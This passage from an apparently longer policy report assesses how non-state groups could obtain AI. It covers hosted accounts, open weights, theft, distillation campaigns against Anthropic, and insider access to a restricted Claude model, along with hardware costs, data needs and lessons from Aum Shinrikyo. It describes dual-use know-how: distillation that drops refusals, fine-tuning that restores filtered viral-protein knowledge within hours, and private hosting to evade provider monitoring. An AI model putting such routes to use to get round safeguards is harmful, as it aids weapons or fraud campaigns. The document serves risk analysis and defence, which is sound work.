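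The volume of extracted text was large enough to be useful. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. If the extracted text were split equally three ways, each share would be about 8 to 21 times as much. CNAS exaggerates in describing the difference as "orders of magnitude".

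It is less clear how much distillation improves the student. Epoch AI found that it meaningfully improved performance on specific benchmarks, in a limited set of measurements. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and don't always improve the student. They may also be little help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting rewards for success. CNAS disagrees on that point, because a strong teacher can grade the attempts. A proper test would train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS estimates that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

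Distillation on this scale suits a company much better than a cell. It requires a student model good enough to learn from the answers, the compute to train it, and engineers who can choose useful questions and discard bad answers. IAPS cites Anthropic's view that large campaigns still need substantial compute. If each of the 24,000 accounts had been a $20 monthly subscription, one month of access would have cost $480,000, nearly ten times a small cell's whole budget.

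Distillation also has to continue if the student model is to keep up with new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. A provider can prevent further distillation by closing the accounts, though the student model keeps the capabilities it has already gained. A company can keep staff working on this problem all year, but very few armed groups could afford to.

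A small group could distil a modest model by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a few thousand of a stronger model's answers about one subject. The result could be useful for that subject and little else. Asking the stronger model directly would usually be simpler, unless the group expected to lose access to it or wanted to work in private.

The large distillation campaigns matter more for most groups, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish open-weight models that anyone can download. Anthropic adds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this danger, but its reasoning is plausible, since a developer copying a model's coding ability has no particular need to copy its refusals.

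### Training from scratch

A group that trained its own model would have the weights, know how to produce them, and not depend on a developer or provider. Training a frontier model remains infeasible for non-state groups, and Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Some published cost figures make training look much cheaper than it is. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which is within reach of a gang like Conti. But as RAND notes, the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even if the gang could rent the chips for the final run, it wouldn't know which run to carry out without that earlier research.

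If a group trains its own model, chip sellers and cloud companies could refuse to supply it before or during training. Once the model is trained, nobody could withdraw it, but the group would have to make any improvements itself. Training makes more sense for a small, specialised model, such as an image classifier for one kind of object, though adapting an existing open model is usually less work even then.

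### Help from an insider or a state

An employee, a contractor or a government might give a group a model's weights or a login to a hosted model. A group that receives the weights is in the same position as one that stole them, while a login gives it access through an account the company did not intend it to have.

In the clearest reported case from 2026, members of a private online forum logged in to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorization. Anthropic announced the model in April but held back its general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and shared it with about 40 large firms so that they could repair their systems first. The forum members were using it on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic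 contractor and had legitimate credentials. The group also used information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with human feedback. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic publicly confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026). It had found no sign that its own systems were compromised, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. The users reportedly built simple websites and attempted no cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they held back to avoid being noticed. That would have been sensible, since Anthropic could end the access as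 soon as it found out.

A criminal group called Lapsus$ had carried out the Mercor breach, allegedly taking about four terabytes of data. Lapsus$ and the forum members both found weaknesses at suppliers, and neither needed the resources of a state. A developer that shares a model with dozens of partners and contractors depends on the security of all of them. The case is good evidence that a small group can use a restricted frontier model for a while, but much weaker evidence about whether such a group could steal one.

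A state could give a proxy group the weights of a private model, but it has reasons not to. It couldn't retrieve the weights or stop the proxy from passing them on, whereas if it ran the model on its own servers, it could cut off access whenever the proxy misbehaved. If the proxy needs its own copy, the state can more easily deny having supplied an open-weight model. Since the proxy can already download a good open-weight model for free, the state's most useful contribution may be hardware and trained people.

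### Comparing the routes

Most non-state groups can realistically either use a hosted model through an account or download a model and run it themselves, and a group can do both. It might ask the hosted model difficult but innocent-looking questions and do its sensitive work on a weaker downloaded model, where nobody else can see it. Stealing a model, distilling one on a large scale or training a frontier model is mainly an option for organisations with far more money or skill.

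| Route | What the group holds | Cost | Skill needed | Who can cut it off | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted account, own or shared | Permission to use the model | About $20 a month for a basic subscription | Asking good questions | The provider, a cloud company, a reseller or a government | Automatic while access lasts |
| Open-weight download | A permanent copy | Free, plus hardware or rented servers | Modest for small models, engineering for large ones | Nobody, except the owner of any rented servers | The group must install each new release |
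| Stolen weights | A permanent copy of one version of a private model | Up to $1 million for an OC3 operation, plus hardware | Ten experienced security professionals or an insider, then engineers | Nobody, except the owner of any rented servers | Require another theft |
| Distillation | Its own model, with part of the teacher's ability | Thousands of accounts and substantial compute for a large campaign; far less for one narrow task | A machine-learning team for a large campaign | The teacher's provider can stop further copying but can't recall the student | Require further distillation |
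| Training from scratch | Its own model and the know-how behind it | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier | A large research and engineering team | Chip sellers and cloud companies, until training ends | The group must develop them |
| Insider or state | A login or a copy | Anything from nothing to a large bribe, or dependence on a sponsor | Little for a login, engineering for a large model | The company or sponsor can end a login but can't recall a copy | Automatic with a login; a copy needs a new transfer |

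## Hardware, hosting and data

To run a downloaded model, a group needs a machine with enough memory to hold it.

### How much memory a model needs

The chips that run AI models, called accelerators, work quickly only on numbers held in their own fast memory. The space a model takes up there depends on how many weights, or parameters, it has and on how precisely each is stored:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

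Developers often train models at 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Whoever runs the model can round the weights to 8 bits or 4 bits, which saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2.5, needs about 1,050 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it needs about 525 GB, which fits on a server with eight 80 GB accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, and leaves 115 GB free.

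The model needs some of that free space as working memory. In each of its layers, it stores two sets of numbers for every token it has read or written in a session, so that it doesn't have to compute them again:

memory per session = 2 × layers × numbers per set × bytes per number × tokens

Suppose the model has 60 layers and each set contains 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes. Every token then takes up about a quarter of a megabyte. A chat of 2,000 tokens needs half a gigabyte, and an agent working through a task of 100,000 tokens needs about 25 GB. The server could hold over 200 of these chats at once, but only four of the long tasks. (Some newer designs compress the stored numbers and need much less.)

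| Model size | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Minimum hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 30 GB | 15 GB | One 24 GB consumer graphics card |
| 1.05 trillion parameters | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | Eight 80 GB accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi K3) | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB accelerators |

These are minimums. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 accelerators, over three times as many as the weights alone require. The extra chips probably let a company serve many users at a good speed. A group with a handful of users could manage with fewer if it could get the software working on a setup Moonshot doesn't recommend.

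### What the hardware costs

Rental prices vary between cloud companies. A reasonable working figure is $4 an hour for an H100 and $5 for the newer H200, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assumed in October 2026. A month has about 730 hours, so the 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model would cost

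8 accelerators × $4 × 730 hours = $23,360 a month

The 8-bit version would fit on eight H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each, at a total cost of $29,200 a month. Running Kimi K3 on 64 H100s would cost about $187,000 a month.

A small cell with $50,000 could run the trillion-parameter model for two months. A ransomware business with millions of dollars could afford Kimi K3 as well. *Sovereign by necessity?* still considers organised criminals unlikely to be among the main attackers using frontier AI, because of the infrastructure and skills required. For the largest gangs, the skills look like the bigger obstacle.

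A group could also rent for less than a month. Twenty hours on the eight-chip server would cost $640, and a full week $5,376. A cell preparing a single attack could therefore use a very large model for a small part of its budget, while a group running a sustained campaign would have to pay the rent every month.

Buying makes sense only for a group that expects to use the server for more than a year. At Zhang's price of roughly $40,000 per chip, eight would cost $320,000, or about 14 months' rent. The owner also pays for electricity. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Eight chips would draw 10 to 14 kilowatts, about as much as ten American homes. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1,500 to $2,100 a month. An armed group could supply that much power with a diesel generator, but it would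 need steady deliveries of fuel and a way to cool the machines.

### When it is cheaper to run a model than to pay a host

Companies that host open-weight models charge by the token, so a group saves money by running the model itself only if it uses enough tokens:

break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of hardware ÷ hosted price per token

AISI estimated that its cyber test runs with GLM-5.2 cost 46 cents per million tokens. If a host charged the same for the trillion-parameter model, $23,360 would buy about 51 billion tokens. A group would have to process over 19,000 tokens a second nonstop for a month to use that many. At the price of AISI's runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the group would need to use almost 2 trillion tokens to break even.

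The average price in AISI's runs was probably so low because agents repeatedly reread text the host had already processed, which hosts often discount. A group that mostly generated new text would pay more per token. If the host charged $2 per million tokens, the group would have to use about 12 billion a month, or 4,400 a second, for its own server to break even, which is still far more than a small organisation is likely to need. Hosts can charge so little because they share each server among many customers, whereas a group with its own server pays for every hour the server sits idle.

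The calculation for a small model on one consumer card comes out much the same. To write a token, the card has to read through all the weights once, so its memory speed sets a limit:

tokens per second in one session ≤ memory speed ÷ size of weights

A card that reads 1,000 GB a second could generate at most 67 tokens a second in a single session with a 15 GB model, or about 175 million in a month of continuous use. If the whole computer costs $3,000, lasts two years and draws half a kilowatt, with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it costs $198 a month, including the purchase price. The same money would buy about 430 million tokens from a host at 46 cents per million, well over twice as many. The card could generate more by handling several sessions at once, but a host would probably charge less for such a small model than for GLM-5.2.

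Running a model privately seldom saves money, even for someone who already owns a gaming computer. At 67 tokens a second, the electricity alone costs about 42 cents per million tokens, nearly as much as AISI paid for a far more capable model. A group that runs its own model is therefore mostly paying for secrecy and for access that nobody can withdraw.

### Owned, rented and third-party hardware

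| | Own hardware | Rented cloud server | Third party runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $320,000 for eight accelerators; a few thousand dollars for a gaming computer | $32 an hour or about $23,000 a month for eight accelerators | From about a cent to a few dollars per million tokens |
| Power | 10 to 14 kilowatts for eight accelerators; about half a kilowatt for a gaming computer | Included in the rent | Included in the price |
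| Who can see the use | Nobody outside the group, although the seller knows about the purchase and a captured machine may contain records | The cloud company knows the account, the payments and the hours, and may be able to inspect the machine | The host processes every prompt and can record it |
| Who can end it | Nobody remotely, but the machine can break and the authorities can seize it | The cloud company | The host |

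A rented server is more private than one of the other two options and less private than the other. The cloud company doesn't normally read the model's output, but it knows that a customer is renting eight expensive accelerators and how they are paying. Third-party hosting requires the least skill but reveals the most information to the provider.

Switching hosts helps only if the developer can't withdraw the model. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, this was because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, not the platforms. The article advises governments to store copies of open weights and keep enough hardware to run them, because a hosting service can close as easily as a developer's own service, and a militia could decide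 to do the same for the same reason.

The article also cites a letter to the US government from the Little Tech Association, written on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association argues that even when the weights of a very large model are public, most people will use it through cloud companies, which can verify customers, record activity and limit use. The association wanted to keep Chinese open-weight models available to American firms, so it had an interest in saying that misuse could be caught elsewhere. The memory calculations support its argument for a model the size of Kimi K3, but not for one that fits on a gaming card, because users can run that model without a cloud company.

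### How little computing some harms need

Many harmful uses of AI don't require a model with a trillion parameters. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines what someone could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at RAND, first checked how quickly such models were improving and then estimated how much computing several digital campaigns would require.

For the first part, Puri collected the scores of over 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to May 2025. With a reduction that large, a capability that needed two data-centre chips can run on a gaming card. However, the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so 35% was a middling result even then. Puri also accepts that tuning to public tests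 may exaggerate what small models can do.

For the second part, he chose four kinds of campaign and based their scale on past cases.

| Campaign | Past case | Simulated output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost Ubiquiti Networks over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 messages | 15 to 30 days |
| Political disinformation | A network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
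| Sexual deepfakes | The DeepNude app, released in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams reported in 2023 | One spoken reply at a time | 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, and used measurements on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, to work out how much computing each piece took. The speed a campaign requires is then roughly

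required speed = total computing for all the pieces ÷ time allowed

He ran this calculation many times with different values for inputs such as model size and message length. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten because a real campaign might involve extra work, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower estimates by ten to allow for more efficient software.

Even with that margin, most of the estimated ranges fell within what a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra could do. Ten V100s exceeded every upper estimate, and Puri writes that such a cluster would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

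A rough check on the disinformation campaign supports him. At the top of his range, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. The gaming card described above could generate them in under two days, and a host charging 46 cents per million tokens would bill less than $5. Computing is hardly a constraint on a campaign like this, whether or not the group owns the hardware. The voice scam, though, requires a fast chip even for a single call, because the model must process speech and reply within a second or two.

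The simulation doesn't show that the campaigns would work. In the phishing case, Puri assumes the attacker already controls the company email accounts, though gaining that control may be the hardest part of the fraud. He leaves out the computing needed to adapt a voice model to a particular person, reasoning that some scams don't require it. The estimates also exclude the work of creating thousands of social media accounts, getting past the platforms' moderators and collecting the money.

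It is also not certain that models this small are good enough. Puri says it is "not totally proven". He cites experiments in which language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in which people spotted fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. For phishing, though, his main evidence comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. He points out that small open models have since overtaken it on a leaderboard based on users' preferences, but a model that users prefer may still write worse phishing emails. The experiments also mostly measured how people reacted to individual messages or recordings, and keeping up a deception for two weeks is harder.

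The study is good evidence that hardware won't stop these four kinds of harm, but weaker evidence about how much small models increase them. It provides little evidence about long cyberattacks, which are hard even for the largest open-weight models.

Puri adds that ordinary businesses and laboratories use as much computing as these campaigns, or more, so a seller couldn't identify an offender from the size of the order. He overstates this by claiming that all five legitimate uses he examined need more. He estimates that a day of call-centre transcription takes at most 100 trillion operations, but by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, even his smallest disinformation campaign would take about 10,000 trillion. The point still holds for his larger examples, such as training a product recommendation system.

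### What a model already knows and what a group must add

Hardware lets a group run a model, but some uses also need data the model has never seen. General models learn from huge collections of web pages, books and code, so they already know the major languages, common programming tools and much published science. They can also pick up subjects that make up very little of their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in a few of the English pages it was trained on.

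Fraudsters and propagandists can do a lot with an unmodified model because it can already write, though they may need their victims' names and some details about them. Other uses depend on information that is local, recent or unpublished.

For example, an armed group may want software to recognise objects in drone video. A model that does well on photographs from the web may do badly on this video, because the photographs usually show things from the ground and in good light, while a drone's camera looks down from a distance, often through dust or at night. To adapt the model, the group would need footage from similar cameras in similar terrain, and people to label what is in it. Only groups that already fly drones will have some footage of their own.

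A group also needs information about its target. No training set contains the current layout of a company's network or the times when a particular building is empty. An AI agent inside a network can discover some of this information itself. For a physical target, somebody usually has to go and look, and what they learn can soon be out of date.

Such data is harder to get than weights. Footage of one valley or the details of one network are useful to very few people, so nobody else has a reason to produce and share them, and each group has to collect its own. Specialist data also requires people who know the subject well enough to tell good examples from bad ones. WMDP, a public collection of documents and test questions on hazardous subjects, reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, four times a small cell's budget. It was designed as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and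 a collection of actual dangerous knowledge might well cost more.

### Laboratory results

Data might matter most in biology. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that when computing and programming skill are easy to come by, control over data could be among the best ways to limit dangerous biological models. They propose five levels of protection. The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0, without restrictions. Level 1 would cover the genetic sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The higher levels would cover data on what viruses do, such as how easily they spread, with the strictest controls on results about variants more dangerous than the natural virus.

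The proposal treats laboratory results as more sensitive than sequences. Many sequences are already public, but finding out what a change to one does normally takes an experiment, because cells and bodies are too complicated for anyone to predict the effect reliably from the sequence alone. If this is right, a group with a good model and every public sequence would still lack the information it most needed, and could get it only from a laboratory.

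Bloomfield and colleagues say that this is an assumption. Some existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function, and if larger models get better at this, the scheme would need revision. The proposal would restrict only new data, since nobody can recall what is already on the web. This makes sense as a policy, but it would do nothing about data that a group could download today.

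### Removing hazardous data from training

Three recent experiments tested how well developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, and two also measured how much new data it takes to undo the filtering.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the collection in the main phase of training. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program to check whether they were hazardous. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

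The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects. They did much worse on the hazardous subjects, and no better than chance when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the most anyone had used in such a test. The filtered models resisted throughout, for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

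O'Brien and colleagues reported that the models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, so fully recovering the lost ability would presumably take more data. Maiwald and colleagues misread this figure as the amount needed for recovery, and conclude that anyone could undo the safeguard for less than $100. The mistake makes little difference to the cost of computing, because ten times as much fine-tuning would still cost only about $500 at the rental price they use.

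Discussing their own work, O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly do it for thousands. They expect the bottleneck to be good data, which would take perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent collecting such data relates to how well it works.

Rathi and Radford tested a more precise method, which removes individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. If a page about cooking contains one sentence about medicine, a document filter must either keep the sentence or discard the page. Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove ordinary medical knowledge instead, without harming knowledge of biology.

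Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, which they report as a 7,000-fold slowdown. When they filtered whole documents, the slowdown was only about 30-fold. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that matter are much larger than the ones they tested. But the 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learns from filtered data, so it isn't an estimate of the computing that somebody with medical texts would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford also found their method ten times more robust against deliberate fine-tuning than a leading technique for removing knowledge from a finished model.

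The third experiment had a more worrying result. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them were worse at predicting features of viral proteins but about as good with other proteins. As in the medical experiment, the effect was greater in larger models.

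They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart on the main test within 1.4 billion tokens, which is less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in training. The largest model needed the most computing, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). They converted this into a price as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved) × hourly rent

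With an H100 running at 34% of its top speed, the work would take 12 to 20 hours and cost $47 to $79. The cost of recovery rose steeply with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested that. The models' skill at predicting viral proteins is only a rough indication of what someone could do with them, and Maiwald and colleagues do not claim to have measured the ability to cause harm.

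The price leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. This omission is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. It would be misleading for the unpublished laboratory results that worry Bloomfield and colleagues, where the data could cost thousands of times more than the computing. Filtering therefore offers little protection unless the missing information is hard to find.

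A user can also get around the gap left by filtering without fine-tuning the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's handling of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. They argue that the risk is limited because a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That argument is fair for a single fact, but less so for a long project, where a model might help someone understand and combine hundreds of documents.

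Filtering also offers little protection against the harms in Puri's simulation. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with a harmful request. Writing a scam email takes the same skills as writing an ordinary letter, so a developer could not remove those skills without making the model useless for ordinary letters.

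One result from the protein experiment supports controls on new biological data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model got worse mostly at those families. It did not generalize from related families to the missing ones. If larger models behave the same way, a group that wanted a model to be good at a particular family of viruses would need data about that family, and couldn't compensate by renting more chips.

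## Specialist staff, practical know-how and organisation

A group with a model, a server and some data still needs people who can use them, and it may have to change how it works. Armies have had the same problem with earlier technologies. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state or other actor can adopt a new way of fighting only if it can both pay for the technology and change how it recruits, trains and operates.

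### Who adopts a new technology

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory has two variables. The first, financial intensity, is how much an innovation costs to adopt. It is low when the technology has a large commercial market, and high when only armies want it and each unit is expensive. The second, organisational capital, is an organisation's ability to change. Horowitz judges it by how much the organisation experiments, how broadly it understands its own job, and how old it is, because old organisations tend to have settled habits.

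Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have them. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little but requires a group to recruit and train in a new way. He found that older groups were less likely to adopt it. The Provisional IRA, for example, had money and explosives but never used suicide bombing.

In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, critics of the theory argue that a terrorist group's size is a better guide to its flexibility than its age, the measure he used. The two measures can conflict. If small groups change course more easily, a five-person cell that has existed for twenty years is rigid by age but flexible by size. So the theory is more useful for comparing technologies than for predicting which group will adopt one.

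Different uses of AI get very different scores:

| Use of AI | Financial intensity | Organisational change required |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a hosted model for advice | Very low | Almost none; one member opens an account |
| Running a downloaded model | Low for a small model, moderate for a large one | Some; at least one person has to keep the software working |
| Building AI into regular operations | Low to moderate | High; the group needs new roles, training and leaders who act on the results |
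| Developing a frontier model | Extremely high | Extremely high; the group becomes a research organisation |

The technical skills increase in roughly the same order. Zhang starts with someone who can only type prompts into an existing product, then moves up through people who can run their own copy of a model, build automated workflows around it and change its weights.

On this reading, almost any group can adopt hosted AI, and frontier development will stay with large companies and a few states. The third row is harder to predict. A group can afford the software and still get little from it because nobody has time to learn it or commanders ignore its output. Boko Haram reportedly created units for AI, the kind of change the theory describes.

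Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, puts more weight on price and availability. In *Power to the People*, she argues that terrorists and insurgents seldom use the most advanced weapons and prefer technology that is cheap, versatile, and easy to get, use and hide. Her main historical cases are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle, which both spread far beyond the control of the governments that worried about them. She thinks the danger is greater now because companies and hobbyists develop so much technology in the open and sell or give it to everyone.

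The two theories conflict less than they seem to, since the technologies that interest Cronin would mostly score low on both of Horowitz's variables. Her cases also differ in how much organisation they needed. One person could throw a dynamite bomb after a little preparation, but an insurgency armed with AK-47s needed recruits, training, commanders and a supply of ammunition for years, even though the rifle itself was cheap and simple.

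A chatbot meets nearly all of Cronin's criteria, except that its provider can switch it off. A small open-weight model doesn't have that limitation. The criterion they meet least well is "simple to use", because anyone can ask a model a question, but it can take a specialist to notice a wrong answer or carry out a correct one.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that tacit knowledge matters in weapons work, in a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. The American weapon designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement that newcomers acquired by working beside experienced people. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, the skill could die out with the people who had it, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it even if it had the documents.

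They also pointed to how long other countries had taken to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after the war to test its own. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, but its first test came more than five years after the government's January 1947 decision to build a bomb. These delays are imperfect evidence, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years however much their designers knew.

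Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on the history of state programmes and of Aum Shinrikyo's. She argued that expertise and organisation were often greater obstacles than materials. Much of the knowledge belonged to teams, so bad management or excessive secrecy could waste it even when each scientist was competent. Zhang summarises her three categories of people, in which novices have only a general education, sub-experts know the theory of a relevant discipline but have no practical experience of weapons work, and experts have both.

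Whether AI can fill the gap depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. Zhang uses the sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge as weak, somatic or communal. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Communal knowledge, such as which published results colleagues don't trust, comes from belonging to a group of practitioners.

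A language model seems well suited to supplying the weak kind of tacit knowledge, because its training data includes many forum posts that explain what manuals leave out, and it can answer repeated follow-up questions. It can describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it. It can supply only part of communal knowledge, because practitioners write down only some of their doubts.

### Aum Shinrikyo

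Aum Shinrikyo was a non-state group that had money and educated people but managed them badly. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a cult that grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled around two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries, and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

Some of the cult's leaders had strong qualifications. According to a US Senate staff report archived online by the Federation of American Scientists, the chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult's research facilities were better than his university's. The head of public relations had a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

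On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult's biological programme, which began earlier and involved several attempted attacks, appears to have harmed nobody.

The fullest account of why is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. It found that secrecy confined the sensitive work to a small leadership group, so the programmes could not draw on other members' skills. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, adds that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites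 were for.

The cult's hierarchy let it direct money and labour to a project very quickly, and about 100 members built and ran the sarin plant. But it also left technical decisions to people badly placed to make them. The founder, Shoko Asahara, appears to have restarted the biological programme in 1992 on a whim. The man in charge of it had trained in agricultural and veterinary medicine and then in virology, and lacked practical know-how with the bacteria he was supposed to work with. The cult went ahead with its attacks even though tests on animals had shown no effect.

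Fear of the police also disrupted the work. When the authorities arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, so it later had to start again.

Danzig attributed the difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes partly to the kind of knowledge each required. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports him saying that bacteria demand "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. This fits the theory of tacit knowledge, but the programmes also differed in their staff's expertise. Aum's chief chemist was working in his own field, while the head of its biological work had the wrong specialism. The gap might have been smaller with a well-matched biologist.

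People draw different lessons from the failure. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes it as a sign that biological terrorism on a large scale is much harder than many have claimed, since even a rich and motivated group couldn't do it. Bleek agrees that it is harder than its popular image, but thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. A more competent group might therefore do better. (Asahara had his own theory, which was that the Americans had exaggerated the threat to trick groups like his into wasting their time.)

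A language model could have helped with one of these problems, the cult's unwillingness to let outside experts into the secret, because members could have asked it questions without recruiting anyone. It could also have flagged the animal tests as a reason to stop. But the cult already had that information and ignored it, and it seems unlikely that Asahara would have heeded the same warning from a model.

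### Secrecy and control

Aum's difficulty with secrecy is common to covert groups, as the political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders have to delegate work to members who may be careless, greedy or more violent than the leaders want. To control them, leaders need reports, accounts and regular communication, all of which can help the police. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept payrolls and expense records, and American forces captured many of these documents. A group that keeps no records and rarely communicates is safer but wastes more money and makes more mistakes.

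AI could ease this trade-off by letting fewer people do the same work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows about a plan has a 2% chance each month of exposing it, through carelessness, arrest or a change of heart. The chance that the plan stays secret is

chance of secrecy = (1 − 0.02)^(people × months)

After a year, it is about 9% with ten people and about 48% with three. The advantage grows with time, so it matters more to a long campaign than to an attack that takes two weeks to prepare.

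But AI also creates new ways for a secret to get out. Even if a group runs its own model so that no provider can read its questions, conversations saved on a captured laptop would be as useful to investigators as al-Qaeda's expense claims. A group that relies on one engineer to run its model also has a serious problem if the engineer leaves or is arrested. Zhang expects only groups in his highest organisational tier, which starts at a hundred members, to have formal systems for preserving knowledge.

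### What a cyber force needs

Cyber operations also depend on skilled people, although the work is digital and a model can do more of it directly. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the security scholar Max Smeets asks why many states have set up military cyber commands but few have used them to much effect. He divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. The right-hand column of the table is a rough judgement based on the tests of 2026.

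| Element | What it includes | How much of it AI could supply |
|---|---|---|
| People | Analysts who find flaws, developers, operators, testers and administrators, but also linguists, lawyers and managers | A growing part of the technical work; someone still has to choose targets and judge results |
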